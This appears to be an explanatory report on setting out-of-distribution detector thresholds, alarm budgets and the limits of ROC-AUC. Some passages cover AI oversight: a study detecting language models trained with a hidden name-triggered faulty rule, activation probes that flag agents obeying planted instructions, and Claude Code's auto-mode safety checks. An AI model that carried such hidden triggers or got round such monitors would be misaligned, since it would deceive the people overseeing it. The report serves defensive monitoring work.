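# Setting Thresholds for Out-of-Distribution Detectors at a Fixed False-Positive Rate, and What ROC-AUC Leaves Out

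## How an out-of-distribution detector turns a score into an alarm

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model learned from. It is needed because a trained classifier returns one of a fixed set of answers for any input, even when all of them are wrong. An app that sorts animal photographs into cats, dogs, horses and so on will name an animal even when a user uploads a photograph of a car. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, explains the term with a similar example. Such a mistake is more serious in a hospital. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) notes that a model trained to recognise certain skin lesions may be given images of a different skin condition or of skin with no lesion. A detector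 runs alongside the model and raises an alarm on such inputs, so that a person can check them before anyone acts on the model's answer.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same population as the detector's normal data. For the app, that population is the animal photographs its users ordinarily send. An input from any other population is out-of-distribution (OOD). Under Zhang and colleagues' stricter mathematical definition, a population is OOD only if nearly all of its probability falls where the normal population has none. Real cases are less clear-cut, since a toy tiger can look very much like a tiger.

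The developer also has to decide which inputs count as normal. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because the right answer is still "dog". A developer whose reference photographs are all sharp might want the detector to flag it. This choice determines which alarms count as false, so it has to be made before any measurement.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector gives each input a score, which can be computed in many ways. A higher score means the input is more likely to be OOD.

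- **Softmax confidence.** The last step of a classifier, the softmax, turns its outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, describe a baseline that takes the highest of these probabilities and puts a minus sign in front, so that low confidence gives a high score.
- **Distance in feature space.** Each input becomes a point whose coordinates are numbers from inside the network, and the score is its distance from the reference data. Dimitrić, Risojević and Simić (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing Scene Classification*, average the distance from a new image to its nearest training images, usually the nearest five.
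- **A linear probe.** This is a weighted sum of a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute), with weights fitted to labelled examples of two kinds, such as honest and deceptive answers. A probe of this sort looks for one named kind of input, so it is not an OOD detector in the strict sense, but its score needs a threshold just the same.

The threshold *t* is the score above which the detector raises an alarm. If *s*(*x*) is the OOD score of input *x*, the whole rule is:

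alarm if *s*(*x*) > *t*; no alarm otherwise.

Raising the threshold *t* produces fewer alarms on ordinary inputs but lets more OOD inputs through. The score itself does not determine *t*. In *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021) say the choice depends on the risk the application can accept. To find the value of *t* that matches that risk, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend tuning it either on ID data or on a separate set of OOD examples not used in the final evaluation.

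### Ten photographs, scored

Suppose the animal app receives ten photographs, five ID and five OOD, and its detector gives them the invented scores below. In each row, the last two columns show the result of setting the threshold just under that row's score, so that its photograph and all those above it raise an alarm.

| Photograph | Population | OOD score | OOD photographs caught | ID photographs flagged |
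|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | OOD | 0.93 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Teapot | OOD | 0.86 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Bicycle | OOD | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Blurred dog | ID | 0.64 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Oak tree | OOD | 0.55 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Horse at dusk | ID | 0.42 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sheep behind a fence | ID | 0.35 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Toy tiger | OOD | 0.28 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Cat | ID | 0.12 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
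| Dog | ID | 0.05 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The true-positive rate (TPR), or detection rate, is the share of OOD inputs that raise an alarm. The false-positive rate (FPR), or false-alarm rate, is the share of ID inputs that do. With the threshold at 0.50, the car, teapot, bicycle and oak tree raise correct alarms and the blurred dog raises a false one, so the TPR is 4/5, or 80%, and the FPR is 1/5, or 20%. This pair of rates is the operating point at that threshold.

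Lowering the threshold to 0.25 also catches the toy tiger, which raises the TPR to 100%. But the horse and the sheep now raise alarms too, so the FPR triples to 60%. Three of the eight alarms are false, but the FPR is 3/5 rather than 3/8 because it is the number of false alarms divided by the number of ID inputs, not by the number of alarms.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows every operating point the detector can reach as the threshold varies, with TPR on the vertical axis and FPR on the horizontal axis. Here the curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is above 0.93 and no photograph raises an alarm. As the threshold moves down the table, the curve rises one fifth for each OOD photograph and moves right one fifth for each ID photograph, until it reaches the top right corner, where every photograph raises an alarm.

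ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. The curve takes five steps to the right, each 0.2 wide, at heights of 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 1) = 0.84.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Pairing every OOD photograph with every ID photograph makes 25 pairs. The OOD photograph has the higher score in all five pairs for each of the car, teapot and bicycle, in four for the oak tree and in two for the toy tiger. That is 21 pairs out of 25, or 0.84. ROC-AUC is therefore the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with a tie counted as half. A perfect detector has a ROC-AUC of 1 and a useless one 0.5. Because ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, it is convenient for comparing detectors but can mislead someone who has to run one at a particular threshold.

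Detectors of this kind matter for AI safety because a language model may act on cues that its supervisors do not notice, and an alarm on unusual internal activity could flag such cases for a person to inspect. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested this idea in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, using two small open models that they had trained to follow a faulty rule when certain names appeared in the prompt. Detectors discriminated well on some tasks, but none worked on all of them. The best ROC-AUC on addition was 1.000 for both models, while the best on questions about city populations was 0.987 for Mistral 7B and 0.581 for Llama 3.1 8B.

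### Two different measures called FPR95

Most papers on OOD detection also report a figure at one operating point, usually FPR95 (also written FPR@95), the false-positive rate when the true-positive rate is 95%. Its meaning depends on which class researchers call positive, which varies between papers.

With OOD as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues define it this way, as do Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents.

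When ID is the positive class, a "true positive" is an ID input that the detector accepts, and a "false positive" is an OOD input that it accepts. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ID inputs and flags the other 5%. Dimitrić and colleagues use this definition, as do *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) and *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026).

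For the ten photographs, the two measures differ even though the detector is the same. Each class has only five inputs, so "at least 95%" means all five. Catching all five OOD photographs requires a threshold below 0.28, which raises false alarms on three of the five ID photographs, so FPR95 is 60% with OOD as positive. Accepting all five ID photographs requires a threshold of at least 0.64, which misses the oak tree and the toy tiger, so FPR95 is 40% with ID as positive. ROC-AUC is 0.84 either way, provided the score is reversed when the labels are swapped.

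Humblot-Renaux and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that papers disagree about whether ID or OOD is the positive class, and the disagreement persists. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of that benchmark, treats ID as positive, while version 1.5 treats OOD as positive. Zhang and colleagues justify the second choice by citing a founding paper of the field, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, but Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list that paper among those that treat ID as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, treats OOD as positive but defines FPR@95 as the false-positive rate when 95% of ID data is correctly classified. Taken literally, that rate would be 5% for every detector, so the reported figure is presumably the share of OOD images the detector misses.

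A single comparison may even mix the two measures. Thulasidasan and colleagues treat OOD as positive and compare their method with published results for ODIN, an older detector based on softmax confidence. In one test, with small photographs from ten classes as ID, they list an FPR95 of 25.5% for ODIN and 1.91% for their own method. But Humblot-Renaux and colleagues count the ODIN paper among those that treat ID as positive. If they are right, 25.5% is the share of OOD images that ODIN missed, while 1.91% is the share of ID images that the newer method wrongly flagged. The newer method is probably better, since its ROC-AUC is also higher (99.45% against 92.1%), but we can't tell by how much from the two FPR95 figures.

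Translating a figure takes one subtraction, once the reader knows which convention lies behind it:

TPR at 5% FPR (OOD positive) = 1 − FPR95 (ID positive).

The benchmark by Rozumnyi and colleagues consists of 655 photographs that carry a label from ImageNet, a standard image collection with 1,000 classes, but show something outside all of those classes. For EVA02-L, a strong image classifier, the best of 21 detectors reached an FPR95 of 65.0%, with ID as the positive class. This means that at a threshold that raises false alarms on 5% of ID images, the detector misses 65.0% of the OOD photographs.

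The subtraction restates the same operating point. The false-alarm rate at which the detector would catch 95% of those photographs belongs to a different point on the ROC curve, and finding that point requires the scores.

When OOD is the positive class, subtracting FPR95 from 1 does not give the detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate. In one of the tests by Mittag and colleagues, the engine control of a simulated lunar lander sticks partway through the flight, and the best detector has an FPR95 of 0.509. At the threshold that catches 95% of the scores from faulty flights, 50.9% of the scores from normal flights raise false alarms. It would be wrong to conclude that the detector catches 49.1% of faults at a 5% false-alarm rate.

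One practical advantage of treating ID as the positive class is that the threshold depends only on ID data, which an operator normally has. Setting a threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs would instead require a sample of the OOD inputs to come. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues treat OOD as positive and report the same measure under a less confusing name, the share of missed OOD inputs at a 5% false-positive rate. From here on, this report also treats OOD as the positive class and converts figures from papers that use the other convention.

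### Three example detectors

Ten photographs are too few to show what happens at false-alarm rates of 1% or less, because a single false alarm already means 20%. Smooth score distributions avoid the problem. Consider three invented detectors, A, B and C, each facing its own population of OOD inputs. For all three, the ID scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The OOD scores are normal too, with these means and standard deviations:

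| Detector | Mean of OOD scores | Standard deviation of OOD scores | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.84 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| B | 2.33 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 3.68 | 2 | 0.95 |

If a detector's ID scores are normally distributed, we can assume without loss of generality that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Subtracting the ID mean from every score and dividing by the ID standard deviation doesn't change the order of the inputs, and the ROC curve depends only on that order.

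The ROC-AUC follows from the pair-counting definition. Draw one OOD score and one ID score at random and subtract the ID score from the OOD score. The difference is again normal. Its mean is the OOD mean μ, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, 1 + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the OOD scores. The OOD input wins the pair when the difference is above zero, so

ROC-AUC = Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) ),

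where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below *z*. For detector A the fraction is 1.84 / √1.25, for B it is 2.33 / √2 and for C it is 3.68 / √5. All three come to about 1.65, and Φ(1.65) is 0.95.

Detector A's OOD scores are clustered slightly above most of the ID scores, as they might be if the same mildly unusual kind of input kept arriving. Detector B's OOD scores have the same spread as the ID scores but are higher. Detector C's OOD scores are higher on average than detector B's but vary widely, as one would expect from a mix of very unusual inputs and inputs that look almost normal.

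## Deciding how many false alarms are affordable

Detectors A, B and C can each run at any false-alarm rate from 0 to 100%, so the operator has to choose one. Somebody must deal with every alarm, and the number they can deal with is a sensible place to start. The false-alarm budget α is the highest false-positive rate the operator accepts. When people review each alarm, it comes from one division:

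α = reviews available per day / ID inputs per day.

Suppose a service receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are OOD, and has two reviewers who can each check 100 alarms a day. Allowing 200 false alarms among the 999,900 ID inputs gives α = 200 / 999,900, or about 0.02%.

Reviewers also have to check correct alarms. At a 0.02% false-positive rate, detector B raises about 11 of these a day, which hardly matters here. Where OOD inputs are common, the operator should subtract the expected number of correct alarms from the review capacity before dividing. The 200 false alarms a day are also an average. If they arrive independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about √200, or 14, and exceeds 200 on roughly half of all days. A team that has to clear its queue every day might aim for an average of 175, which keeps the count at or below 200 on about 97% of days.

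### Where 5% and 1% come from

Most published results use a 5% false-positive rate, regardless of traffic. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of how researchers evaluate OOD detectors, calls this the most common setting. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tuned their detector, ODIN, to that rate without giving an operational reason. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still uses it.

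The one-in-twenty convention probably comes from statistics, where Ronald Fisher made it a customary standard of significance. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes Fisher in 1929 calling it "an arbitrary, but convenient, level of significance". In a passage on field trials, quoted in the trade magazine PharmTech, Fisher said that experimenters who found one in twenty too lenient could use one in fifty or one in a hundred.

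Those rates suit benchmarks and people who judge a few experiments a year. Liang and colleagues had 10,000 ID test images, so a 5% rate left 500 of them above the threshold, enough to set it fairly precisely. A 0.02% rate would have left only two. A clinic that screens 200 images a day could tolerate a 1% rate, which means two false alarms a day. At the same rate, the service with a million inputs would get about 10,000.

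### How many alarms are correct

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends on the base rate π, the share of all inputs that are OOD. Out of *N* inputs, π*N* are OOD and (1 − π)*N* are ID. The detector raises π*N* · TPR correct alarms and (1 − π)*N* · FPR false ones. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms cancels *N*:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR).

In the example, π is 0.0001. Detector B has a 1% false-positive rate when its threshold is 2.33. Its OOD scores have the same mean, so the detector catches half of the OOD inputs at that threshold. The table gives the results for this and other rates.

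| FPR | False alarms per day | Correct alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 75 | 0.15% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22 | 2.2% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 11 | 5% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% loses more than half of the detections, and about 98% of the alarms are still false. A better detector would not make the 5% setting usable. ODIN caught 95.7% of OOD images at that rate in one of its best tests on photographs, but with 100 OOD inputs in a million, even a detector that caught all of them would have a precision of 0.2%.

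A detector with low precision can still be useful. Two reviewers who checked 200 inputs at random each day would see an OOD input about once in 50 days. With detector B at a false-positive rate of 0.02%, they would see 11 a day. However, they might stop paying attention when 19 out of 20 alarms are false.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) is the classic statement of this problem. It imagines a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events, of which two are intrusions. A limit of 100 false alarms a day allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but then at most two alarms in 102 are real. The rate has to fall to 0.001% for two thirds of alarms to be real, even if the detector catches every intrusion. The anomaly detectors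 in Axelsson's comparison had false-positive rates at least ten times too high.

There was little evidence on how many false alarms people tolerate. Axelsson knew of no experiments with security staff and relied on studies of control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. These studies suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. More than two decades later, Erbacher (2022) wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate is.

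An operator who wants a minimum precision *P* can turn the formula round:

FPR = TPR · π / (1 − π) · (1 − *P*) / *P*.

For a precision of 50%, the last fraction is 1, so the false-positive rate can be no higher than about the base rate times the detection rate. Detector B reaches that precision only at a threshold of 4.87, where it catches 0.55% of OOD inputs, or about one every two days, which would leave the reviewers with almost nothing to do. In this example, it seems better to accept a precision of 5% or to put a second check between the detector and the reviewers.

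### What counts as one alarm

The division above assumed that each input could trigger its own review. But a language-model agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. If a detector scores every step and an alarm at any step requires a reviewer to read the whole task, then the alarm unit, meaning what gets reviewed after an alarm, is the task. The budget is then reviews per day divided by ID tasks per day. A false-positive rate means little without its unit. For example, Axelsson's 100 false alarms a day are 0.1% of events but 0.01% of log records.

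Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out how the two rates relate for monitors that read an agent's activations. These monitors look for named kinds of behaviour, such as obeying a planted instruction, so they are not OOD detectors in the strict sense, but the arithmetic is the same. If each of *n* steps in a harmless task has an independent chance *p* of a false alarm, the chance of no alarm at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Hence

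task false-positive rate = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A 5% rate per step becomes 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty.

Steps in one task are rarely independent, so the false-alarm rate per task can fall anywhere from *p* to *np*. It is *p* if some odd but harmless tasks set off the alarm at every step and the rest never do, and *np* if no task raises more than one false alarm. For ten steps at 5% per step, the range is 5% to 50%.

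To get from a task budget α to a step rate, the operator can solve the formula for *p*:

*p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*n*).

For α = 5% and ten steps, this gives a step rate of 0.51%. Dividing α by the number of steps gives 0.5%, which keeps the task rate at or below 5% however the steps depend on each other, but may be stricter than necessary. If the false alarms all fall on the same tasks, the task rate will be 0.5%, a tenth of what α allows. Tasks also differ in length. With a step rate of 0.5% and independent steps, a harmless task of 50 steps has a 22% chance of an alarm.

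Calibrating on each task's highest score is simpler. A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score exceeds the threshold, so the operator collects harmless tasks, records the highest score from each and chooses the threshold that only a share α of those scores exceed. With 2,000 harmless tasks and α = 1%, 20 of the 2,000 recorded scores should lie above the threshold. This method accounts for dependence between steps without having to model it. It also accounts for varying task lengths if the collected tasks resemble the live ones, although long tasks will still raise more than their share of the false alarms.

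Longer tasks make detection harder at the same task budget. Suppose detector B scores tasks with independent steps, and a bad task contains one OOD step. At a 5% budget, B flags 75% of bad tasks that have a single step. If each bad task also has nine ordinary steps, B's false-positive rate per step must fall to 0.51%, and it flags about 43% of bad tasks, including a few where the alarm comes from an ordinary step.

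### What an alarm sets off

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) ties the tolerable false-positive rate to the consequences of acting on an alarm. A false alarm that only adds a line to a log does almost no harm, so a rate of 5% or more may be fine. If an alarm blocks an action or a request, each false alarm stops a user who did nothing wrong.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an automatic mode that uses two rates for this reason. Its checks look for dangerous actions, so they too are not strictly OOD detectors. According to Claude Almanac's *Auto mode*, a fast first filter wrongly flags about 8.5% of actions, which is tolerable because a flag only triggers a slower second check. BestHub's *What Problem Does Claude Code’s Auto Mode Actually Solve?* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4% for both stages together, measured on 10,000 real requests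 inside the company. Even at that rate, a session of 100 harmless actions would have a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block if errors were independent. A block is a fairly minor setback, though, because the agent usually finds another route or asks the user.

A second stage would also help the service with two reviewers. Suppose detector B runs at a 1% false-positive rate and passes its 10,000 false and 50 correct alarms to an automatic check that lets through 2% of the false ones and 90% of the correct ones. The reviewers still get 200 false alarms, but with 45 correct ones instead of 11. Their capacity limits only the false-positive rate of the whole pipeline, so the first threshold can be much looser.

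Human reviewers also miss dangerous cases. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's commands while doing coding work. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures in support of its own automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not dedicated reviewers. Still, the decline suggests that an operator should count only the reviews people can do attentively, which may be far fewer than they can click through.

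If an alarm shuts the system down, the false-positive rate must be much lower. An operator who can tolerate one false shutdown a year, with a million inputs a day, needs a rate of about 0.0000003%. At that threshold, Detector B would catch roughly one OOD input every six weeks, out of 100 a day. An ordinary calibration set is also too small to confirm such a rate, so a shutdown should depend on more evidence than one score. An operator who can assign a numerical loss to each kind of error can derive the threshold from those losses instead.

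### Fixing the detection rate instead

Limiting false alarms does not guarantee a useful detection rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, detector B misses 89 of the 100 OOD inputs each day. If any one of them could cause a disaster, the operator may prefer to fix the detection rate and accept the resulting false-positive rate. For detector B, catching 95% of OOD inputs requires a threshold of 0.69, which gives a false-positive rate of about 25%, or nearly 250,000 false alarms a day.

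*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2018) showed how to set a threshold for a chosen detection rate without labelled OOD inputs. Its example is a survey of freshwater insects in which the classifier was trained on some species and the samples contain others. The method needs a sample containing only known species, an unlabelled mixed sample, and the share *m* of the mixed sample that is OOD, which a biologist may be able to estimate.

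Let *F*(*t*) be the share of a population's scores that are no higher than *t*. The mixed sample combines the two populations, so

*F*_mix(*t*) = (1 − *m*) · *F*_ID(*t*) + *m* · *F*_OOD(*t*),

and therefore

*F*_OOD(*t*) = (*F*_mix(*t*) − (1 − *m*) · *F*_ID(*t*)) / *m*.

The left side is the share of OOD inputs that a threshold at *t* misses. The method estimates both terms on the right from the samples, then picks the highest threshold that keeps the estimated miss rate within the target *q*. Suppose *m* is 10%, and 82% of clean scores and 74.3% of mixed scores fall below some threshold. The estimated miss rate is then (0.743 − 0.9 × 0.82) / 0.1, or 5%, and the false-positive rate is 18%.

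Dividing by *m* magnifies sampling error. Had the mixed share come out at 74.8%, the estimated miss rate would have been 10%. Liu and colleagues proved that the true miss rate is at most *q* + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each sample contains more than

*n* = ½ · ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) · (1/ε)² · ((2 − *m*)/*m*)²

inputs. With ε and δ both at 5% and *m* at 10%, that is about 315,000 inputs per sample. With *m* at 0.01%, the base rate of the million-input service, it is about 350 billion. The bound is loose: in simulations, samples of up to 10,000 generally reached the target when *m* was large, but often fell short when both *m* and the sample were small. The guarantee also survives a change in the live base rate, so an operator can build the mixed sample from places where OOD inputs are more common, provided they are of the same kinds.

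That proviso is the method's most demanding assumption. Future OOD inputs must come from the same population as those in the mixed sample, which rules out an adversary who invents new ones, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The operator must also know *m* or an upper limit for it. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), an extended version of the work, reports that overestimating *m* by one percentage point or less raised the detection rate by at most 4.7 points but the false-alarm rate by as much as 24.6.

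The method also does not limit the false-positive rate. The guarantee holds even for a detector with random scores, which has to flag 95% of all inputs to catch 95% of OOD inputs. On six standard datasets in the 2022 paper, aiming for 95% detection gave false-positive rates from 0.06% to 85.05%. When OOD inputs are rare and a single miss is dangerous, Liu and colleagues see few options besides collecting more data or accepting more false alarms. Accepting more is realistic only if false alarms are easy to handle, for example by passing the input to a slower but safer system.

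## What ROC-AUC says about a detector, and what it cannot say

Once an operator has set a maximum false-positive rate, the natural way to compare detectors is by the share of OOD inputs each one catches at that rate. Most papers compare them by ROC-AUC instead, which can give a very different result. Detectors A, B and C all have a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but at a 1% false-positive rate A catches 16.5% of OOD inputs, B catches 50% and C catches 75%.

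### Two readings of the same area

Counting pairs showed that ROC-AUC is the chance that a random OOD input outscores a random ID input. It is also the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%, with equal weight on each:

AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR(*u*) d*u*, where *u* is the false-positive rate.

If we set the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen ID input, the false-positive rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100%, because that input is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of ID inputs. The true-positive rate at that threshold is the chance that a random OOD input outscores the chosen ID input. Averaging this chance over all choices of ID input gives both the chance of a correct ranking and the average detection rate, so the two are equal.

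On the second reading, ROC-AUC gives very little weight to the false-positive rates that matter to an operator with a small budget. Rates up to 1% take up a hundredth of the width of the graph, and the detection rate can't exceed 1, so they contribute at most 0.01 to the area. The service with two reviewers has a budget of 0.02%, so the rates within its budget contribute at most 0.0002. A detector that catches every OOD input within that budget and one that catches none could have almost the same ROC-AUC.

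Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023) object to AUC in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, citing experts who told them that antivirus software can tolerate a false-positive rate of about 0.01% at most. *Combining Biomarkers by Maximizing the True Positive Rate* (2019) notes that medical screening tests also need a very low false-positive rate, which is one reason statisticians developed the partial AUC, the area under the ROC curve over a limited range of false-positive rates.

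### What a high ROC-AUC guarantees

A high enough ROC-AUC does force the detection rate up, even at a low false-positive rate. Suppose the detection rate at a false-positive rate of α is TPR(α). The ROC curve never falls as it moves right, so everywhere to the left of α it is no higher than TPR(α). The space above the curve therefore contains a rectangle of width α and height 1 − TPR(α). All the space above the curve adds up to 1 − AUC, so

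α · (1 − TPR(α)) ≤ 1 − AUC,

and therefore

TPR(α) ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC) / α.

A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.999 must catch at least 1 − 0.001/0.01 = 90% of OOD inputs at a 1% false-positive rate. With a ROC-AUC of 0.99, this lower bound falls to zero. In general, the bound is above zero at a false-positive rate of α only if the ROC-AUC exceeds 1 − α. At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, the ROC-AUC must therefore exceed 0.9998 to guarantee any detections, and it must reach 0.99998 to guarantee 90%.

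In the worst case, a detector can have a high ROC-AUC and still catch nothing at a low false-positive rate. Suppose 1% of the ordinary photographs sent to the animal app come from phones with a faulty camera, and these score higher than every OOD photograph, while the other 99% score lower. The ROC-AUC is 0.99, but any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 1% flags only photographs from the faulty phones. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) showed in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* that any curve that runs from the bottom left corner to the top right without falling is the ROC curve of some pair of score distributions, so such a detector is mathematically possible.

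### Three detectors with the same area

The score distributions of A, B and C are less contrived. Their ID scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so a false-positive rate of α puts the threshold at *z*, the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For α = 1%, *z* is 2.33. OOD scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the share of them above *z* is

TPR(α) = Φ( (μ − *z*) / σ ).

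| False-positive rate | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.03% | 11% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% | 62% |
| 1% | 16.5% | 50% | 75% |
| 5% | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| 20% | 98% | 93% | 92% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

Detector A's OOD scores cluster around 1.84, which is below the 1% threshold, and few of them exceed it. Detector C's OOD scores are so spread out that many lie far above any score an ID input is likely to get. Others overlap with the ID scores, so C still misses 3% of OOD inputs when it flags half of all ID inputs.

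The curves of A and B cross at a false-positive rate of about 9%, those of A and C at 11%, and those of B and C at 16%. C is the best of the three below 11%, and A is the best above it. The three areas are equal because A's advantage at high false-positive rates exactly offsets its disadvantage at low ones, but that advantage doesn't help an operator who can accept a rate of only 1%.

The example uses detectors with equal ROC-AUC for simplicity, but a detector with a higher ROC-AUC can also catch fewer OOD inputs at a given false-positive rate. Raising the mean of A's OOD scores to 2 would lift its ROC-AUC to 0.963, the highest of the three, but at a 1% false-positive rate it would still catch only 26% of OOD inputs, about half as many as B.

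### Curves with a dent

At false-positive rates below about 0.012%, Detector A also catches fewer OOD inputs than random flagging would.

The slope of the ROC curve at any threshold is the density of OOD scores there divided by the density of ID scores, because lowering the threshold slightly flags the inputs whose scores lie just below it. If a higher score is always stronger evidence that an input is OOD, this ratio never falls as the score rises. The curve then never gets steeper from left to right, so it is concave, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. Gneiting and Vogel proved that the curve is concave if and only if the ratio never falls as the score rises.

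For detector A, the ratio rises to 19 at a score of 2.45 and then falls, because the OOD inputs are all mildly unusual while a few ID inputs are very unusual. At a score of 4 the ratio is about one half, which is weak evidence that the input is *not* OOD. The ROC curve therefore starts almost flat, below the diagonal that random flagging would produce, and then bends upwards. Detector B's curve is concave because its ID and OOD scores have equal spreads. Part of detector C's curve is also not concave, but only at false-positive rates above 89%, which are too high for practical use.

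Dents are common. Gneiting and Vogel point out that curves measured on real samples are usually not concave, although much of that may be noise. Omar and Ivrissimtzis (2019), in *Using theoretical ROC curves for analysing machine learning binary classifiers*, report that the measured curves of machine-learning classifiers quite often run below the diagonal near one end. Their classifiers tell a live face from a photograph of a face, so they look for a named kind of input and are not strictly OOD detectors. When they tested a simple classifier on people it had not been trained on, the smooth curve they fitted to its scores ran below the diagonal at the strictest thresholds.

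Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, describes a way to repair a dent in the ROC curve without a new detector. For each input, the operator uses one threshold with probability *p* and another with probability 1 − *p*. The resulting true-positive and false-positive rates are weighted averages of the rates at the two thresholds, so varying *p* reaches every point on the straight line between the two operating points. A line across a dent lies above the curve.

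For detector A, the best line starts at the corner where no inputs are flagged and touches the curve at a threshold of 2.17, which flags 1.5% of ID inputs and 25% of OOD inputs. An operator limited to a 0.02% false-positive rate would flag a random one in 75 of the inputs above that threshold. This catches 0.34% of OOD inputs instead of 0.03%. In the million-input service, that means catching one OOD input every three days instead of one a month, which is still poor. The operator also needs a sample of the OOD inputs the service will receive, because ID scores alone do not show where the dent in the curve is.

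A concave curve, whether natural or repaired, comes with a stronger guarantee. Such a curve lies on or below some straight line through its point at α. The space between that line and the top of the graph is a triangle, and the space above the curve is at least as large. When TPR(α) is at most one half, the smallest possible triangle belongs to the line through the bottom left corner. That line reaches the top at a false-positive rate of α / TPR(α), so the triangle's area is α / (2 · TPR(α)). This can't exceed 1 − AUC, and hence

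TPR(α) ≥ α / (2 · (1 − AUC)), as long as the right side is at most one half.

Beyond that point, a line that starts higher up the left edge forms the smallest triangle, and the bound becomes 1 − (1 − AUC) / (2α). The table compares the guarantees at a 1% false-positive rate.

| ROC-AUC | Guaranteed TPR, any curve | Guaranteed TPR, concave curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 10% |
| 0.98 | none | 25% |
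| 0.99 | none | 50% |
| 0.995 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 95% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a ROC-AUC of 0.95 guarantees a true-positive rate of only 1% if the ROC curve is concave. Detector A's curve isn't concave, and its true-positive rate there is below 1%.

### Low areas that hide a useful detector

Ranking by ROC-AUC can also lead an operator to reject a good detector. Suppose a fourth detector, D, scores 20% of OOD inputs higher than every ID input and separates the rest from ID inputs no better than chance. It ranks the OOD input above the ID input in every pair that involves the first group and in half of the other pairs, so its ROC-AUC is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. This is "weak" in Gneiting and Vogel's suggested vocabulary.

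At a false-positive rate of 0.02%, however, detector D catches 20% of OOD inputs. With 100 OOD inputs a day, that is 20 correct alarms a day, compared with 11 a day for detector B and about one a month for detector A. If the operator raised the threshold a little further, so that it was above all ID scores, every alarm would be correct.

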